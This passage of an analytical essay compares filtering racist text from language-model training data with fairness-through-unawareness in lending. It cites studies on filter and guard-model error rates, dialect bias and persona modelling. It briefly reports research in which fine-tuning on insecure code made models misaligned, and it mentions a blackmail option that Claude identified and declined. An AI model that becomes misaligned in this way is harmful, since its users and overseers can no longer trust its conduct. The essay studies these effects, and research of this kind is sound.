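Even the broader material has limits. Seven months after those results, in December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey led Anthropic's account of its research on what happens inside its models, so this criticism comes from within the company.

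Training an assistant on a few hundred letting policies that contain the phrase "settled character" seems unlikely to help it with the housing association's draft policy. The assistant might learn to object to the phrase but still help write the rule requiring a resident's recommendation. Training that explains why it is wrong to exclude people by ancestry, and what such rules did to the families they kept out, is more likely to carry over to new wording. But nobody seems to have run that experiment, and an approach that works for blackmail may not work for prejudice that is harder to spot.

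### Which abilities come apart

"Modelling a perspective" can cover four abilities, and recognising a perspective and adopting it are the easiest two to separate. Claude did the first without the second in a single answer when it reasoned about the affair, identifying blackmail as an option and declining to use it.

A model can also predict a perspective's judgements without adopting them. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had four large models answer a questionnaire about moral judgement while playing each of 100 personas. The models could give varied and fairly stable answers for the different personas, but they still scored around 90 out of 100 for good behaviour when they answered as themselves.

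Costa and Vicente then fine-tuned the models on insecure code. The models became misaligned, as expected, and their portrayals of other people became cruder. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme answers on the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code instead. Answers for the same persona also varied more between attempts, though much of that increase also appeared after training on secure code. The models' general knowledge did not detectably decline.

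So training a model to act badly may make it worse at understanding how other people judge things, which is a reason to deliberately keep the behavior separate from the understanding. However, Costa and Vicente measured only nuance and consistency. They didn't check the answers against those of real people, and they didn't select their personas for supremacist views.

A model can also learn a perspective without fully adopting it when developers want it to do both. After training on documents about the constitution, Anthropic's experimental models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, because they had learned Claude's values better than they had adopted them.

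Voicing a perspective is harder to separate from the other abilities. The questionnaire couldn't test prediction separately from voicing, because a model predicted a persona's answer by giving that answer. Training against bad behaviour can also affect voicing. Vetter and colleagues cite research by Yi and colleagues in which safety training limited how faithfully models could play openly malevolent characters. A novelist may therefore get a less convincing racist landlord from a model that was trained hard not to behave like one.

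## Differences in what is protected, who holds the knowledge and how success is judged

An argument about an applicant's race applies to a racist outlook only if the two are similar enough, and that depends on who has a claim to fair treatment, who holds the sensitive knowledge and what counts as a successful correction. Further experiments could measure more precisely how learning about racism changes a language model's behaviour, but they couldn't settle whether the two are similar enough.

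### Who has a claim to fair treatment

A Black loan applicant has a claim on the bank not to be treated worse because of her race. If the bank deletes race from its model and the model still treats her worse, the bank has wronged her. Developers don't wrong a supremacist outlook by deleting it. Unlike a person's race, racial supremacism is a fault, and it leads people to commit serious wrongs. If developers could remove every trace of it from a model without making the model worse in other ways, few people would object.

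A defender of the parallel can answer that the argument is about the effect of hiding information, whatever the reason for hiding it. A bank that deletes race from its data out of a sense of justice ends up with the same model as one that deletes it to avoid scrutiny. A filter likewise leaves the same documents in place whether or not its target deserves protection.

That reply works for the mechanism, but the moral difference suggests another way to match up the two cases. In the imaginary town, race was a fact about the applicants, while the prejudice was in past lenders' decisions, which the bank used as training data. Racist text resembles those decisions more than anyone's race. The bank could have avoided the problem by training on a fair record of repayments instead of the old decisions. If the cases are matched this way, fairness research seems to favour removing racist text while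 keeping information about the people it targets.

A record of prejudice can still be useful if other data show that it is prejudiced. In the example of the sales firm, a model given each person's sex and later sales could learn to disregard only the managers' ratings of women, which is better than deleting every rating. Racist text with a label or a historian's commentary is similar, because the model also gets a sign of what is wrong with the text. An unlabelled pamphlet has no such sign, so this version of the parallel supports keeping labelled text but not unlabelled text.

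Some people do have claims in the language-model case, including the families the housing association's policy would exclude and people whose writing a filter removes by mistake.

### Who holds the knowledge

Dwork and colleagues didn't trust the vendor, the company that wants to classify people, so they gave the job of classifying to a trusted data owner. In their credit-card example, the data owner is the advertising network and the vendor is Capital One. The network assigns people to market segments using probabilities that satisfy the fairness condition, and Capital One decides which card to show each segment.

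This division of labour comes with a guarantee. If the network's assignment M satisfies the condition, so does any rule f that the vendor applies to the result:

D(f(M(x)), f(M(y))) ≤ D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

If two people are at a distance of 0.1, their chances of landing in any given segment differ by at most 10 percentage points. Their chances of seeing a card because they are in that segment also differ by at most 10 points, whichever card Capital One chooses for it. Capital One can't undo this protection unless it has other information about the two people.

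A language model has no such boundary, because the same weights store its information about supremacism and produce its advice. A user can ask for a supremacist landlord's opinion, and anyone with an open-weight model can fine-tune it to give that opinion without being asked. An equivalent guarantee would have to hold for every prompt and after any further training, and post-training provides nothing close to that.

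Developers could restore some of the separation by putting the knowledge in a second model, which would check training documents, requests and draft answers while the assistant learned from filtered text. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, built the part that checks training documents. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on unfiltered web text, then wrote short "trigger phrases" summarizing the rhetoric they wanted to remove. One phrase, meant to represent modern white supremacism, was "Social justice warriors hate the white race."

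For each document d and trigger phrase t, they calculated

log P(t | d),

which measures how likely the model thinks the phrase is to follow the opening of the document. The phrase fits better after a supremacist essay than after a recipe, so a high score suggests that the document shares the outlook. They removed the documents with the highest scores and trained smaller models on the rest. These models produced less toxic text than models trained on unfiltered text or on text filtered only with a word list.

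The method depends on the checking model having learned the outlook. Checking models with 128 million and 355 million parameters didn't reliably find text related to the phrases. This supports the premise that recognising a harmful perspective requires representing it, but it also shows that the assistant doesn't have to be the model that represents it.

Keeping the checking model separate from the assistant has advantages. Users never talk to the checking model, so they can't ask it to write a supremacist's speech. The developer can test or replace it without retraining the assistant, and an outside body, similar to the trusted data owner, could run it.

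The main drawback is that the assistant can't explain what it doesn't know. A checker might give the housing association's draft policy a high score for harm, but an assistant that had never learned about exclusionary housing rules couldn't say what was wrong with the draft or suggest a better rule. The developer would have to choose between blocking the request without a useful explanation and letting the assistant edit the policy.

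Checkers also make many mistakes. Eleven people at Cohere, where Ngo and colleagues worked, read a sample of documents. Of those from the highest-scoring tenth, 9.4% were harmful, 83.2% were harmless, and 5.9% described or opposed harmful views. Only 0.7% of the lower-scoring documents were harmful, but there were nine times as many of them, so the top tenth would contain only about 60% of all the harmful documents. The filter they finally used was more selective and removed 3.7% of the text.

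Newer checkers still have trouble telling hateful statements from harmless ones that look similar. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages. Three were guard models, which developers use to screen requests to an assistant and its answers. The harmless test statements included replies that quote hate speech to oppose it. The hateful ones contained no slurs, profanity or explicit insults.

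| System | Harmless English statements flagged | Hateful English statements missed | Hateful Arabic statements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 15.0% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 8.6% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 15.9% |

These systems would flag a far smaller share of ordinary text, since the harmless statements were chosen to resemble hate. The guard models were also built for a different task, judging requests to an assistant under a broad safety policy. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems. Even so, the results suggest that adding a guard model wouldn't reliably make up for an assistant's lack of knowledge, especially outside English.

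A checker may also lack the facts it needs. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming if an unknown adult sends it to a child, but innocent if the child's older sister is planning a surprise present. Similarly, whether the housing association's grandparent rule excludes an ethnic group depends on who has lived in the town and for how long. A checker that could ask about this and understand the answer would need many of the assistant's abilities. The developer would still have trained a capable model on harmful text, though one that users couldn't reach.

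### What to measure a correction against

Measures of fairness conflict. For example, if 80% of one group and 60% of another would repay a loan, a lender cannot have both perfect accuracy and equal approval rates. People can disagree about which is fairer while agreeing on the approval rates and the number of mistakes.

Real records are less complete, since a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Small samples can mislead too. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if a system has the same 10% error rate for ten groups, and an auditor tests 100 cases from each, the highest and lowest measured error rates will still differ by about 9 percentage points on average.

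Moral harm from an assistant's advice leaves even less of a record. No data set shows which of an assistant's answers were influenced by a racist outlook, and a family that doesn't get a flat is unlikely to learn that an assistant edited the letting policy. Researchers can measure how a training corpus describes different groups, but balancing those descriptions is a poor substitute for judging which text is harmful.

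In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of balancing on sentences from a large web crawl. They used 97 keywords to find mentions of groups, then used a classifier to label each sentence's description of the group as positive, neutral or negative. Among racial and ethnic groups, white people had the highest share of negative descriptions, at over 20%. They then removed negative sentences until at most 1% of the sentences about each group were negative. Afterward, the word "supremacist" appeared in sentences about white people 19% as often as before.

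By this measure the text became fairer. But one sentence the researchers listed as a candidate for removal reported that three white men had made racist comments while assaulting someone. It describes the attackers negatively because of what they did, and a model needs reports like that to learn about racism. The classifier was also trained on judgements from another language model, which the researchers acknowledged might be biased. They didn't train a language model on the balanced text, so the effect on its behaviour is unknown.

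People also disagree about which moral judgements need correcting. Pock and colleagues imagine a model that rates helping a friend spread fake news as acceptable. Most developers would treat this as an error and retrain the model, but Pock and colleagues suggest first considering whether the answer reflects a system of moral meaning that exists in society, perhaps one that puts loyalty to friends first. The answer may still be bad, but a developer who changes it is choosing between moral views, which is different from correcting a wrong prediction about who will repay a loan.

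The similarity measure of Dwork and colleagues had much the same problem, since it was also meant to be a public and revisable social judgement. They considered how to build the measure by asking a panel of experts about as few pairs of people as possible. AI developers could likewise publish the cases they use to judge an assistant, and civil rights groups could propose changes. How well this would work depends on how much people already agree.

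Racial supremacism is the easier case. A panel could readily agree that an assistant should treat a rule excluding people by their grandparents' address like one excluding them by ancestry, if the town's history makes the two nearly equivalent. In the tests Sabadin and colleagues used, individual English-speaking annotators separated hateful statements from harmless ones with a balanced accuracy of 99%. That figure is inflated because the English test's builders had dropped statements on which most annotators disagreed with the intended answer. On the French version, balanced accuracy was only 70%, and annotators called 55% of the supposedly harmless statements hateful. So people who agree that supremacism is wrong can still disagree about which sentences express hatred.

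A political example is harder to judge. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compares four filters for training text and three guard models with the judgements of two linguistics students. One sentence was an accusation that the Democratic Party uses asylum as a pretext to bring in large numbers of foreigners as voters. None of the filters flagged it, but all three guard models classified it as unsafe. One student objected that removing it would exclude some political points of view. Of the 500 sentences they reviewed, the students wanted to keep 54 for this kind of reason and remove 17 for being politically slanted.

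Some readers will see the sentence as ordinary partisan argument, while others will notice that white supremacists also claim that politicians are bringing in foreigners to outvote the existing population. A developer could avoid ruling on the sentence by requiring the assistant to give equal help with comparable arguments from the other side, but someone would still have to decide which arguments are comparable. For example, readers might disagree about whether an accusation that Republicans restrict voting to win elections is a fair match.

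Another option is to let users choose the standard. Dwork and colleagues asked, but did not answer, whether people could choose different similarity measures for the services they receive. That makes some sense when the measure protects the person choosing it. In the housing example, though, the user is the association and the people at risk are the families applying for flats. The association would be setting the standard for its own treatment of those families, like a bank defining fairness for its own loans.

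A method for enforcing a standard can also be used to enforce a bad one. Ngo and colleagues warned that someone could use their trigger phrases to remove opposition speech from training data. The comparison with the similarity measure is therefore convincing for racial supremacism, which people mostly agree is wrong and need better ways to detect. For the asylum sentence, a public process of revision would make the developer's choice easier to challenge, but it might never lead to agreement.

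### Whose text the filters remove

Even when people agree on a standard, the labels developers use to apply it can be discriminatory. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a widely used collection of web text, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. C4's creators had removed every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions.

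Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each page with a model trained on tweets and US census data. The list had removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Only 31% of a sample of removed pages were mainly sexual, while others were about medicine, science, law or politics. Of the removed pages they checked that contained the word "gay", 36% were neither offensive nor sexual.

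African American English is rare in C4 mainly because of which pages the collection drew on. It makes up 0.07% of the filtered collection, and would make up only about 0.12% if the word list had removed none of it. But the list still removed a large part of the African American English in those pages.

Learned classifiers can have the same problem because they reproduce the judgments of the people who label their training data. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained a classifier on one widely used set of labelled tweets. It classified 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. It also missed 7.9% of the offensive or hateful tweets in White-aligned English, compared with 1.1% of those in African American English.

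Here, fairness through unawareness fails in the filter itself. The classifier has no information about who wrote a tweet, but it uses words common in one dialect as evidence of abuse, much as the bank used postcodes. The people whose writing it misclassifies have the same kind of claim to fair treatment as loan applicants, so this case doesn't depend on an analogy between race and moral perspectives.

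Later filters haven't solved the problem. *Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that 13 of 16 automated filters were more likely to remove African American Language, another name for the dialect, than White Mainstream English. Removing less isn't always better for its speakers, though. Annotators who knew the dialect judged that many of the pages C4's word list removed reinforced stereotypes or were otherwise inappropriate. But their agreement about which texts were stereotypes was no better than chance, so a filter trained on their labels would have had no consistent standard to learn.

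Filters also affect groups differently depending on what they target. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and found that the reports for ten models didn't mention filtering harmful text. They also ran seven filters on web pages that mentioned people with entries in Wikidata, a public database. A list of mostly sexual words removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. For women and men from formerly colonised countries, or from minorities with roots there, it removed 3.0% and 1.6%.

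All five filters that targeted harmful language removed mentions of women at least as often as mentions of men from the same background, and usually more often. Pornography accounts for part of the difference, since "pornographic actor" was the occupation most often removed for Western women. Two filters that selected pages for quality removed more mentions of men but left most of the harmful sentences in place. The harm filters also gave different results. One classifier flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that another flagged, so a developer's choice of filter also determines what counts as harmful.

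A 2026 audit by Stranisci and colleagues found a similar pattern in guard models. Qwen3Guard flagged 68.3% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 43.6% of those mentioning cisgender people, while Meta's Llama-Guard flagged 38.1% and 21.5%. These rates are high because every sentence in the comparison had already set off at least one training filter. One list of slurs flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones because it didn't include the relevant vocabulary.

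The two students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. The researchers chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so these figures probably overstate the error rate on ordinary text. Two people also can't represent the range of views about what is harmful.

Developers who keep harmful text and correct the model later still need someone to label the text or score the assistant's replies, and those judgements can be biased. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score replies during post-training. On average, the reward models were 4% less accurate at matching human preferences when the texts were in African American Language than when they were in White Mainstream English. They also favoured replies in White Mainstream English even when the prompt was in African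 American Language. A developer who kept every page in the training data could therefore still teach the assistant to avoid a dialect that some of its users write in.

Awareness of dialect and race can improve annotators' labels. Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without further information, workers answered yes 42.5% of the time. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions gave the tweet's likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they encouraged workers to think about the author's likely race. Some workers may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of them were white, so the lower figures may not be right.

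Developers can also use dialect estimates to compare removal rates, as Dodge and colleagues did, and then adjust the filter, but they need to check the estimates first. Annotators for *Data Caricatures* read pages that a classifier had given a 50 to 60% probability of being in African American Language, and they found no features of the dialect in 55.3% of them. Many of those pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names.
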